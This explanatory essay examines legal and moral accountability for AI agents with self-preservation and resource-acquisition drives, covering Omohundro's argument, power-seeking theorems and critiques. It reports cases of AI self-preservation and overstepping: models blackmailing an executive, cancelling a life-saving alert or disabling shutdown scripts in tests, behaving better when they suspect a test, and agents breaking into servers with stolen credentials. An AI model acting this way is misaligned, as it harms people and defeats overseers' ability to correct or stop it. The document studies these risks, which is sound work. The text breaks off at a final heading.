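# Who is accountable for self-improving AI that seeks to preserve itself and gain resources

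## What accountability requires and which AI systems are in question

Accountability for artificial intelligence (AI) concerns who must answer for harm that an AI system does, to whom, and with what consequences. It is harder to assign when nobody requested the system's behaviour, because blame and much of the law start from what a person chose to do. In 2007 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems able to improve themselves would tend towards efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity, even if no programmer had given them those aims. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that a system will show them unless its design counteracts them. If Omohundro was right, some serious harms will follow from behaviour that no person chose.

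By autumn 2026 this had become a practical question. In July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its AI had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three other organisations during tests, and Meta and Google made similar disclosures. The systems were agents, which take actions over many steps to reach a goal, and there was no sign that anyone had told them to enter another network.

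The main American hacking statute punishes people who break in knowingly, and nobody at these companies appeared to have intended a break-in, so prosecutors and lawyers disagreed about who should be held accountable. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, thought the Justice Department had statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, thought it would be hard to attribute an agent's intentions to the company behind it.

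In *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, Kovacs (2026) reported Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. A public interest law nonprofit has already sued OpenAI in a California court over the Hugging Face attack, and in November the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, brought his own suit.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

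According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), a person is morally responsible when her voluntary actions have outcomes that make it appropriate to blame or praise her. Someone who walks past a drowning swimmer may deserve blame even if no court or regulator hears of it.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor or journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European public officials, but the definition also fits companies fairly well. He insists on the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is only volunteering information. For a similar reason, he does not count transparency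 as accountability, because a company can publish a great deal without any particular body having the job of scrutinising it.

That distinction matters in the California case. OpenAI says it published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, and notified the organisations affected. Bonta alleges that it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Both accounts could be true. On Bovens's definition, the publications, however thorough, would not make the company accountable if it could decline follow-up questions.

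Legal liability, a duty to pay compensation or suffer a penalty, is narrower still. It can be absent or untested while other kinds of accountability proceed. At the end of July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said his company would not take legal action for the time being. By September, Senator Josh Hawley had opened a congressional investigation, which can demand explanations but cannot award Hugging Face damages.

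### Five conditions

Holding someone to account usually requires five things: control over the conduct, knowledge or foreseeability of the harm, fault or another ground of liability, a causal link, and someone identifiable who can pay or be punished. The list combines what philosophers require for blame with what a court needs to act effectively.

Control means that the person could have made events go differently. Several parties share control over an AI system. The developer builds the model, and the deployer puts it to work and gives it access and instructions. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that as people become less able to direct or interrupt complex computer systems, it becomes less reasonable to hold them responsible for what those systems do. He called the result a responsibility gap, where it seems someone should answer for a harm but nobody meets the conditions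 for being held responsible. One reply is that running a system one cannot direct is itself a choice. Bonta's case is similar. According to the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* treats knowledge as separate from control. A cook may have full control of a dish but no way of knowing that the supplier mislabelled the nuts. Courts often require only foreseeability rather than actual knowledge, meaning that a reasonable person could have expected this kind of harm. What is foreseeable changes with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released a self-copying program, a "worm", onto the early internet as an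 experiment and found that it spread much faster than he had expected. Few people had encountered such a program then, so one could at least argue that he had not been negligent, but that excuse would not work today.

AI agents seem to be going through the same change in a matter of months. The law professor Ryan Calo said in August that OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent but that later defendants could not, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026). Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, agreed in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) that only the first company could say it did not know. California's complaint disputes that even OpenAI can say this. It alleges that company officials told the state of more than 80 losses of control during testing, and that OpenAI ignored signs of escape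 in the weeks before the attack. The nonprofit also alleges that OpenAI actually knew of hundreds of rogue agents, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. If the plaintiffs can prove these allegations, they will hardly need to argue about what a reasonable person would have expected.

In the philosopher Joel Feinberg's analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, a person is at fault for a harm when their act made harm inappropriately likely, whether on purpose or through negligence. The harm that followed must also be of the sort the act made likely. California alleges that OpenAI left out or removed safeguards while experimenting with its models, and that the models then escaped and attacked Hugging Face. Such an attack is the sort of harm that missing safeguards make likely. If OpenAI's only lapse had been a blocked fire exit,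 it would have been at fault for blocking the exit but not for the attack.

The causal link is often hard to trace in computing because so many people contribute to one outcome, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. Their standard example is the Therac-25, a radiation treatment machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, poor testing, a confusing interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports all contributed, and the investigators Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner found it hard to blame any one person. An AI agent adds more contributors: the developer, the deployer, perhaps a contractor who built the test environment, and whoever wrote the tools the agent used.

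Even a complete explanation of what caused the harm is of little use to a victim if nobody responsible can pay for it. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when he has too little money to pay the damages he owes. A hobbyist whose agent disables a thousand businesses is judgment-proof, and so is a start-up that has already spent its investors' money.

### The legal terms

Courts and legislatures have developed several ways of putting these conditions together. Six terms recur in the argument over AI.

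| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care | A shopkeeper leaves a spill on the floor all afternoon and a customer slips on it. |
| Strict liability | Liability for harm even where the person took reasonable care | A man who keeps a tiger at home pays for a mauling although he had fitted a sound lock. |
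| Product liability | A maker's liability for harm from a defective product | A kettle's handle snaps off in normal use and the manufacturer pays for the scald. |
| Vicarious liability | Liability for another's wrong because of one's relation to them | A pizza company pays when its rider, hurrying with a delivery, knocks down a pedestrian. |
| Mens rea | The mental state, such as intent or recklessness, that a crime requires | Someone who takes the wrong umbrella by honest mistake has not stolen it. |
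| Legal personhood | The status of holding rights and duties in law, as humans and companies do | A bakery company can sign a lease and face a lawsuit over the rent; its oven can do neither. |

Several of these rules let a victim recover damages when one of the five conditions is missing. The pizza company has to pay even if it trained its rider impeccably. So someone may still be liable for a harm that nobody at an AI company intended or carelessly allowed.

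Much of the disagreement is about which liability rule fits. Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared AI companies to a tiger's owner who did not put a lock on the cage. The owner did not intend the harm but knew it could happen. In Nelson's version, the owner is negligent because the cage had no lock. The traditional common-law rule for wild animals is stricter, making the owner liable even if the cage was locked. The law professor Matthew Tokson described a similar split over AI. Some people would hold companies strictly liable when an agent they deploy breaks out and causes damage, while others would first ask whether the company was careless or the accident unforeseeable.

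AI agents have also been compared with employees. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, wrote that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an AI agent very differently, at least for now. Paul Ohm of Georgetown University told a Senate hearing that if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incidents, they would read like an indictment with a confession attached. But that substitution changes how the law applies. Vicarious liability holds an employer responsible for a wrong committed by an employee, who is a legal person capable of committing one, and an AI agent is not currently such a person.

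### Self-aware and self-improving systems

For the purposes of Omohundro's argument, a self-aware system is one that can model its own workings and situation, which is a narrower meaning than the term has in fiction. Such a system might represent that it runs on a certain server, that an engineer can switch it off and that a monitor reads its output, and use those facts in planning. A robot vacuum that tracks its battery and returns to its dock does this to a small degree.

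Consciousness is the capacity to have experiences, such as pain. A robot vacuum cleaner can represent its own low battery, but nobody supposes that it feels anything, and even a much richer self-model would not settle whether a more capable system is conscious. The self-model is what matters for a developer's accountability, because a system that represents its own off switch can plan around it whether or not it feels anything. Consciousness matters more to whether an AI could itself deserve blame, but the main test even there may be what philosophers call capacity-responsibility, the ability to understand what norms require, reason about what to do in light of them, and control one's conduct accordingly. Whether any of this requires experience is also disputed.

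Self-improvement means that a system changes its own code, training or tools, or builds its successor, to perform better. An AI may edit itself by rewriting the program that runs it, adjusting its trained parameters, or writing a new tool and keeping it for later tasks. It may also help people build the next model, which is already ordinary practice. Anthropic reported that by May 2026 its model Claude generated more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebases, and that human review of this code had become a new bottleneck.

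Accountability depends on which decisions people still make. When AI helps to build a model, people choose what to train, test and release, and a court can ask them why. Their control weakens if they approve code they had no time to read. When a system edits itself after release, the last human decision may be the one that allowed it to do so, perhaps months before the harm. The 2026 break-ins are a poor guide to systems that edit themselves. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's system broke into Hugging Face for information it needed for a task, but did not mention the system rewriting its own code.

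### Where the drives press on the conditions

Each of the four drives most directly threatens a different condition. Self-preservation threatens control. A developer who can stop a system at any time has a great deal of control over it, but much less if the system copies itself elsewhere or hides its actions to avoid a shutdown.

Efficiency makes the causal link harder to trace, at least where a system pursues it by rewriting itself. The version that does the harm may then differ from the version the developer tested and sold. The deployer can say the model was flawed from the start, while the developer can say it changed while the deployer was using it. Creativity makes harm harder to foresee, since nobody has seen the system's new method of reaching a goal before. A court might still find the general kind of harm foreseeable, just as a homeowner can expect a burglary without knowing which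 window the burglar will use.

A system that gathers money, computing power or access to other people's machines can do more damage than whoever started it can pay for. If it ends up running on computers that no one knowingly gave it, that person may also be hard to find.

Fault is harder to establish for all four drives because nobody programmed any of them. But Omohundro argued in 2007 that systems will show these drives unless their design counteracts them. A developer who knows of this tendency and does nothing about it has made a choice, and a court could call that choice careless.

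## Why self-improving systems might develop drives nobody programmed

It is fair to blame developers for ignoring these drives only if there was good reason to expect them. Omohundro gave his reasons for expecting them in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) and *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He started from the worry that the makers of a system that keeps rewriting itself may understand today's version but have no idea what a later one will do. He argued that self-improvement should nonetheless make systems easier to predict in one respect, because it pushes them all towards the same way of making decisions.

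### From having a goal to maximising utility

In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), which presents the second paper, Omohundro describes an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. His argument applies whether the system is a neural network or a theorem prover, and whether its goal is grand or trivial. His running example is a robot that plays chess.

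Once the robot is capable enough, it can change its own software. Most actions help only once, but a better algorithm helps in every future game, so the robot has a strong reason to look for one. Editing is risky, though, because a mistake that altered the robot's goal would also last, and everything it did afterwards might be wasted by its present standards. So it has reason to study its own workings closely before changing anything, and to state its goal explicitly. Studying itself this way requires self-awareness in the limited sense of modelling oneself.

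Engineers might try to forbid self-modification, but Omohundro thought this hopeless with a very capable system. If changing its code would serve its goal, the system will look for a way around any lock on the source code. He also considered giving the system a kind of revulsion at changing its own code, but it might then build a second program to do the work, or add a new layer of software and edit that instead. This is one of the more speculative steps in the argument, since it assumes a system already clever enough to defeat its engineers' precautions.

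The decision rule comes from economics, where John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed it in the 1940s. A rational agent has a utility function, U, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. It also has probabilities, P, for what will follow from each action. It chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

For each possible outcome *o*, the agent multiplies the outcome's value by its chance of happening if the agent takes the action, then adds up the results.

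Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, argues that a neural network would come to behave like this because any other way of choosing wastes resources. He imagines someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. That person will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ever becoming better off by his own standards. Inconsistent probabilities are wasteful too. Someone who puts the chance of rain and the chance of no rain at 60% each should be willing to pay 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 60 pence for one worth £1 if it stays dry. He then spends £1.20 and collects £1 whatever the weather.

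Animals have such flaws too. Omohundro remembered a bird that attacked its own reflection in a car bumper every day for a month. Evolution would correct this only if shiny bumpers were common enough that attacking them left the birds with fewer offspring. A self-improving system can search for flaws that nobody has exploited yet and repair them, at least where the repair is worth the resources it takes. He argued that a system with no such flaws left must act as an expected-utility maximiser.

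### The four drives

Almost any goal takes space, time, matter and energy. Omohundro concluded that four tendencies would follow whatever the utility function happened to reward.

Efficiency means getting more out of the same resources. A system would improve its algorithms, compress its data and keep the memories most likely to help with later decisions. Omohundro expected some of these optimisations to be too complicated for any human programmer to attempt, which would also make the code hard for anyone else to follow.

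A chess-playing robot has reason to preserve itself, even if its programmer never considered survival, because it can't play chess once someone switches it off. By the robot's own measure, that is about the worst possible outcome. It also has reason to protect its goal, since it would play less chess if someone altered it to play checkers as well. According to *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), on the website of Omohundro's company Self-Aware Systems, such a system would also keep copies of its data in different places, because damage is usually local.

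These drives have exceptions. Omohundro acknowledged that a system might delete part of its utility function to save storage, or add a desire for revenge to make its threats believable. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds that a weaker AI might destroy itself to make way for a stronger one with the same goals.

The acquisition drive worried Omohundro most. A chess robot can play better with more computers, and with more money if it can buy computers. In 2008 he told his audience that a carelessly designed chess robot would try to break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources. It would have no built-in reason to care whom it hurt, and would behave like a human sociopath obsessed with chess. The year before, he had made a similar comparison with companies whose only mandate is profit.

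Creativity is the search for new ways to gain utility. Omohundro thought it was the most human of the four drives and hoped it might even lead to music and poetry.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent earns 1 unit of utility a step for 100 steps, and there is a 50% chance that someone will switch it off after step 10. It is sure of the first 10 units and has an even chance of the other 90:

10 + 0.5 × 90 = 55

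Now suppose it can pay 5 units to remove the risk, perhaps by copying itself to another server. It then expects:

100 − 5 = 95

The agent does better by making the trade, and would do so as long as it gave up fewer than 45 units. Its utility function has no term for survival, for the person who wanted to be able to switch the agent off, or for the owner of the other server.

But if the task ends at step 10, the agent earns its 10 units whether or not anyone switches it off afterwards, so giving up 5 to prevent shutdown would only leave it with 5. Giving up 5 units also isn't worthwhile when the risk of shutdown is very small. If the chance is 1%, the agent stands to lose only 0.9 units on average.

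A designer can also change the calculation. Omohundro said that agents would follow the drives unless they were explicitly rewarded for not doing so. If the utility function deducts 50 units for avoiding shutdown, removing the risk yields only 45, and the agent does better to accept the risk and expect 55. But the deduction has to cover every way of avoiding shutdown. If it covers only tampering with the switch, the agent can copy itself elsewhere and expect 95 again.

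### Institutions as a remedy

In his 2007 abstract, Omohundro identified two places to intervene, the design of the first systems and the "social context" in which they operate. He said much more about design. He considered the choice of utility function the critical issue, as in stories where a genie grants exactly what someone asked for.

Omohundro's discussion of institutions was mostly an analogy. He compared AI designers to the American Founding Fathers, who decided what rights citizens should have and then needed a "technology" to secure them, which was the Constitution with its balance of powers. He also wanted non-technologists to help choose the values that AI systems would serve.

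In the talk, Omohundro also suggests that a system trying to preserve itself would benefit from something like constitutional protection for property, because its own resources would then be safer. But neither talk discusses who should compensate people when a system takes their property. Omohundro was thinking about how to prevent bad conduct, and if a constitution prevented it perfectly, there would be no damages to pay.

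### Putting the argument into mathematics

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal, such as staying switched on to finish a task. Bostrom argued that some instrumental goals help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His definition does not mention self-improvement, so it also covers agents that never change their own code.

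Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) modeled the resource argument in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions. At each step, the agent decides how to spend its resources in each region, and its actions may use up resources or produce more. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on each region's final state.

Suppose nothing that happens in one region changes the agent's utility. If the agent can get more out of that region than it puts in, and the surplus would let it do better elsewhere, then every optimal plan takes resources from the region. This is still true if the agent cares mildly about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could lose by spoiling the region.

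In their toy example, each region is a row of bits, and the agent's goal is to have as many 1s as possible in certain regions. It can destroy a bit to get a unit of energy, then use that energy to turn a 0 elsewhere into a 1. If there are enough 0s elsewhere, the agent destroys every bit in the region its goal doesn't cover, except perhaps one. It would do this even if people lived there, without any hostility toward them.

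Some critics had argued that intelligent systems would do better to trade and cooperate with humans. In the model, agents do this only while trade brings in more than force would. The model is also very simple. Its agent is practically omniscient, always finds the best plan, and stands outside the universe it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this separation makes self-preservation awkward to represent, so the model supports the drive to acquire resources much better than it supports the drive for self-preservation.

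Shutdown is central to the theorems of Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, each of which carries a reward. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward. They define the power of a state *s* as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

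POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

V\* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*. R(*s*) is the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent cannot affect. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over reward functions.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent stays in a single state, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

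Turner and colleagues proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. "Most" here refers to the reward functions produced by shuffling the same rewards among different states. If a reward function makes shutdown the best place to end up, but there are many other places to end up, most shuffles will make one of them better than shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, death leads to one final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. An agent maximising its long-run average reward will therefore tend to avoid immediate death under most reward functions, including many unlike the game's own score.

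Turner and colleagues concluded that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They only conjectured that the agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense. They acknowledged that developers usually try to specify a good reward function rather than picking one at random.

### Do the proofs apply to real systems?

Turner and colleagues' theorems concern optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. Real environments are rarely like that, and even superhuman systems are rarely optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), a theorem about trained agents still has to assume that the agent has acquired some goal consistent with its training.

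Turner himself has warned against being too quick to apply results about optimal policies to trained ones. Rewards shape a model during training, but the finished model need not be trying to obtain them. *The Veto Variable* treats it as an open question whether the most advanced models represent shutdown as undesirable at all. Experiments on real models are better evidence on that question than any of these theorems.

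Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes that agents maximise expected utility but doubts Omohundro's argument that optimisation must lead them to do so. The doubt seems reasonable, since the driver with circular preferences could notice that he has gone in a circle and stop, without acquiring a complete utility function. But much of the worry remains even if agents aren't fully rational. In the shutdown example, the agent only has to recognise that 95 is more than 55, and a system that plans even roughly over a long task could do that.

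*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) makes a different objection, that Omohundro assumes a goal always justifies the means. Thorstad develops a similar point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Showing that power would help an agent is therefore only part of showing that the agent will pursue it.

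This is reassuring only to the extent that real systems have comparable scruples. Thorstad thinks language models understand morality too well to take a badly worded goal literally. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is weak evidence of how an agent would behave many steps into a task. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used stolen credentials, even though they could presumably have explained why that was wrong.

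Thorstad also disputes the way Turner and colleagues count reward functions. Suppose engineers replaced the single "off" state with a huge network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where an agent could count sheep forever but never leave. The theorems would then imply that most reward functions make Dreamland the agent's best choice. Either the danger has an easy fix, or a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much alike, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what it will do. Being able to shuffle an agent's values on paper also does not show that it could easily have had different ones. There are many ways to harm an old lady who needs help crossing the road, but that does not make a decent person likely to choose one.

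This is a strong objection to predicting behaviour without any information about an agent's goals. It weakens the shutdown example less, because that example starts from a known goal and a known risk. Thorstad is also arguing against a much bigger claim, that AI systems will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. A company suing over a break-in does not have to prove that.

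Tarsney reports that J. Dmitri Gallow accepts part of the thesis, finding that some instrumental goals are convergent but that power-seeking is not one of them. As Thorstad describes the same work, agents may prefer to keep their options open, but disempowering humans could close some options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

Tarsney finds at least an element of truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal. He also proves that an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they offer. For example, whether more money or more computing power would give an agent more power may depend on what it wants to do. He expects the claim to predict behaviour better when an agent has a real chance of near-absolute power. That leaves much uncertainty about the more ordinary agents that companies are deploying now.

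### Would an AI want a better successor?

The law professor Peter Salib accepts most of the case for instrumental convergence, but in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) he uses it to argue that AI systems would have reason not to improve themselves. He argues that a more capable AI would threaten the AI that built it for the same reasons that it would threaten people. When he writes that an AI would "fear" its successor, he means only that it would act as if it did.

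Suppose an AI that makes paper clips builds a stronger successor and copies its own objective into it. If the objective counts only the clips each system makes itself, the first AI has created a competitor that is better at getting metal.

Sharing a single objective would not solve the problem, because AI systems often learn to value something slightly different from what earned them rewards. Salib describes an AI that researchers trained to open chests with keys. Keys were scarce during training, and when the researchers later gave the AI twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use. An AI rewarded for making paper clips might come to value bending metal, while its successor might find casting more efficient and come to value that instead. The first AI would regard its successor as a dangerous failure. To prevent this, the first AI would have to find its own learned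 goals among billions of parameters and bind its successor to them. Human researchers could not do this when Salib was writing.

Salib argues that what happens next depends on the order in which an AI acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning a successor, or making sure it shares the AI's goals. He works through all six orders. An AI that learned alignment first would have no reason to pause. One that could improve itself before it recognised the risk would do so for a while and then stop, unless it had already solved alignment. He thinks recognising the risk is the easiest of the three and alignment the hardest. So he predicts that, at least if the AIs have any say, progress will level off at roughly human ability until someone solves alignment.

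Omohundro also saw that a system could alter its goals by modifying itself, which is why he expected systems to study themselves carefully before making changes. The disagreement is over whether a capable system could keep its goals intact when it modifies itself. If it could not, its drive to protect its goals would hold back its drive to improve.

Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code, so there is little sign so far of AI holding back from improving AI. This is weak evidence against Salib, however, because he sets aside tool-like systems that people use to improve AI, and people at Anthropic, not Claude, decided to build the next model.

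Salib's argument is also less comforting than its title suggests, because he thinks AIs might cooperate to stop *people* from building better ones, by corrupting research data or adding bugs to code. A laboratory that lost a year's work to such sabotage would still want to know who was accountable.

### Predictable aims and unpredictable methods

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the example of a chess program to answer critics who say that a superintelligent system would be inherently unpredictable. Someone playing against a much stronger program cannot predict its next move but can be very confident of losing. Similarly, an engineer may have no idea how an agent will get more computing power and still have good reason to expect it to try.

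Omohundro's forecasts were of this kind. More than seventeen years before OpenAI's system used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers, he had publicly warned that a system with a harmless goal might break into other machines. He did not predict the details of the break-in, but the general kind of behaviour was predictable without anyone having to design the method or even think of it.

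The prediction is conditional, though, and doesn't include a probability that a particular agent will act this way. Courts have their own tests for how specific a warning must be before a harm counts as foreseeable. Developers and deployers can also supplement the general argument by finding out how long a task will run, how likely they are to interrupt it and what the agent could gain by avoiding interruption. With rough estimates of these, they could work through the shutdown example before giving the agent any access, even without knowing which server it would copy itself to.

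## What experiments and incidents show about these drives

Since 2025, researchers have tried to measure how often AI systems behave as Omohundro predicted. They place models in invented situations where harming someone would save the models from shutdown or further their goals. The break-ins of 2026 also provide evidence from real events.

Experiments and incidents both record behavior, which can have more than one cause. *SurvAIval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, defines self-preservation as any act to prevent, delay or reverse the agent's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, "whatever its reason". A model can meet that definition without anything like a wish to live. It might be trying to finish its task, imitating stories about AI, or taking the only option the experimenters left it. The cause matters to developers because a fix that addresses one cause may not address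 another.

### Blackmail and the cancelled alert

The best-known experiments come from a study Anthropic published in June 2025. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers had 16 models from several companies handle a fictional firm's email. Each model could read the archive, send messages and carry out commands. In one version, the models' instructions included a harmless goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness.

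Nobody suggested blackmail to the model, but emails in the archive showed that an executive called Kyle planned to shut it down and replace it, and that he was having an affair. In some versions, further emails showed that colleagues had already tried and failed to talk him out of the shutdown.

Most of the leading models attempted blackmail. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed an executive in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

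A second scenario trapped Kyle in a server room that was running out of oxygen. The AI controlled the company's emergency alerts and could cancel the one that would save him. The models cancelled it about 60% of the time on average. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94% of runs and Claude Opus 4 in 65%, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did.

In a third scenario, the AI was in no danger. Its employer had changed direction, and a competitor whose interests matched the AI's assigned goal asked for confidential plans. The researchers made clear that leaking them would not improve the AI's standing. All 16 models leaked the plans in at least some runs, from 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 99% or 100% for several others. So a conflict over goals was enough to produce misconduct.

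The study also included control versions with neither the threat nor the conflict. In these, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak came from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, in one of a hundred samples. This is good evidence that the models were responding to their situation and were not simply prone to blackmail.

It is less clear why the models responded that way. In some runs, the researchers gave the model no particular goal and told it that its replacement would be more capable and share all its goals, yet models still misbehaved at high rates. Omohundro's argument doesn't readily predict this, since an agent that cares only about its goal should accept a replacement that would pursue it better. In its written reasoning, the text a model produces before it acts, Claude Opus 4 gave the reason that it could not verify that the new system would have the same priorities. This closely resembles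 the worry about successors that Salib had attributed to AI systems in 2024. But a model's written reasoning may not accurately reflect what caused its action.

### Were the scenarios too contrived?

*I must delete the evidence* (2026) points out that Anthropic's own researchers called the cancelled-alert scenario "highly improbable". An AI office assistant would rarely control an alert that could save its manager from suffocating. A more serious complaint is that the experimenters removed the ethical options. The emails about Kyle's colleagues indicated that persuasion would fail, and Salib accepts that many models would otherwise have tried persuasion first.

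*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed the Anthropic study alongside a 2024 experiment in which a model behaved differently when it thought nobody was monitoring it. It rated the evidence for self-preservation as consistently positive but weak. In the blackmail scenario, the models could protect their goal only by causing harm, so they may have just been solving the problem they were given. Some also reasoned about what was good for the company, not for themselves. Both studies used sudden, obvious threats, so neither tested whether a model would quietly take precautions over weeks.

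These criticisms are a strong reason not to treat 96% as a forecast, but a weaker reason to doubt the finding that the models had no firm rule against blackmail. A person with such a rule would follow it even after politer methods had failed.

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a simpler test. It gave models tasks on a computer containing a script that would shut them down before they finished. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), OpenAI's o3 rewrote or disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs. When explicitly told to allow the shutdown, it still interfered with the script in 7 of 100. Claude and Gemini models almost always complied under the same conditions. The models resisted more often when Palisade told them they would never run again.

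This setup resembles the shutdown example in the last section and involves no affair or suffocating executive. The instruction removed most but not all of the resistance, which is roughly what one would expect if design can only partly counteract the tendency.

### Newer models

Anthropic has since trained its models against this behaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude 4 was Anthropic's most advanced model family at the time of the study and the first whose alignment it assessed during training. The Jerusalem Post reported that no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards had resorted to blackmail in the tests. Explaining principles to the model as well as showing it examples of good conduct worked better than examples alone.

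Models from other companies may have improved too. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran two of the 2025 scenarios to test a prompting method for ethical reasoning. Every model refused to leak the company's files. In the blackmail scenario, the models either refused or reached the response length limit partway through what looked like a refusal. This left little room for improvement, so the experiment provided little evidence about whether the prompting method works.

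It is harder to know how far the improvement extends, because the 2025 scenarios are public and developers can train against them or close imitations. *Narration-of-Thought* therefore concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios. Aengus Lynch, who led the 2025 study, has published some new scenarios with Hughes and colleagues. Their *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026) reports frontier models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers. So by 2026 models had largely stopped blackmailing people in the well-known blackmail scenario, but they still misbehaved in others.

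Tests of direct threats also give mixed results. *SurvAIval* cites one 2026 experiment in which a threat of deletion made Gemini 3 Pro scheme more, at least under altered instructions. In another, telling agents they faced permanent termination had no clear effect on how often they took a rule-breaking shortcut.

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) reports that researchers have also begun to study models that act to protect another model. In the paper's own experiment, a small model had to choose between "keep" and "stop" in invented shutdown scenarios. The paper cautions that choosing "keep" does not demonstrate an intention or motive to survive.

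### Noticing a test

A model with enough self-awareness to tell when it is being tested may behave differently in tests than in real use.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models can observe their own workings. He found the pattern of internal activity that a model produces for a particular concept, added that pattern while the model was doing something else, and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Because he had chosen the concept, he could check the answer. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. That is too often to be luck, but engineers could hardly rely on asking a model what it is doing.

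Models seem to have become better at recognizing what situation they are in. In its 2025 study, Anthropic prompted models to consider whether they were being evaluated. The models blackmailed, leaked information and cancelled alerts less often when they suspected they were. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in about 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in under 7% of those where it concluded that it was a test.

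Salib infers that models may behave worse in the real world than in the laboratory. That is plausible, but the researchers did not randomly assign the models' beliefs about whether they were being tested. Some runs may have led the model to think about both ethics and testing, and a model may state that a situation is real partly because it is already planning to act. Even so, a developer can no longer treat a perfect test score as strong evidence of safety without checking whether the model recognised the test.

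### Taking computing power and money

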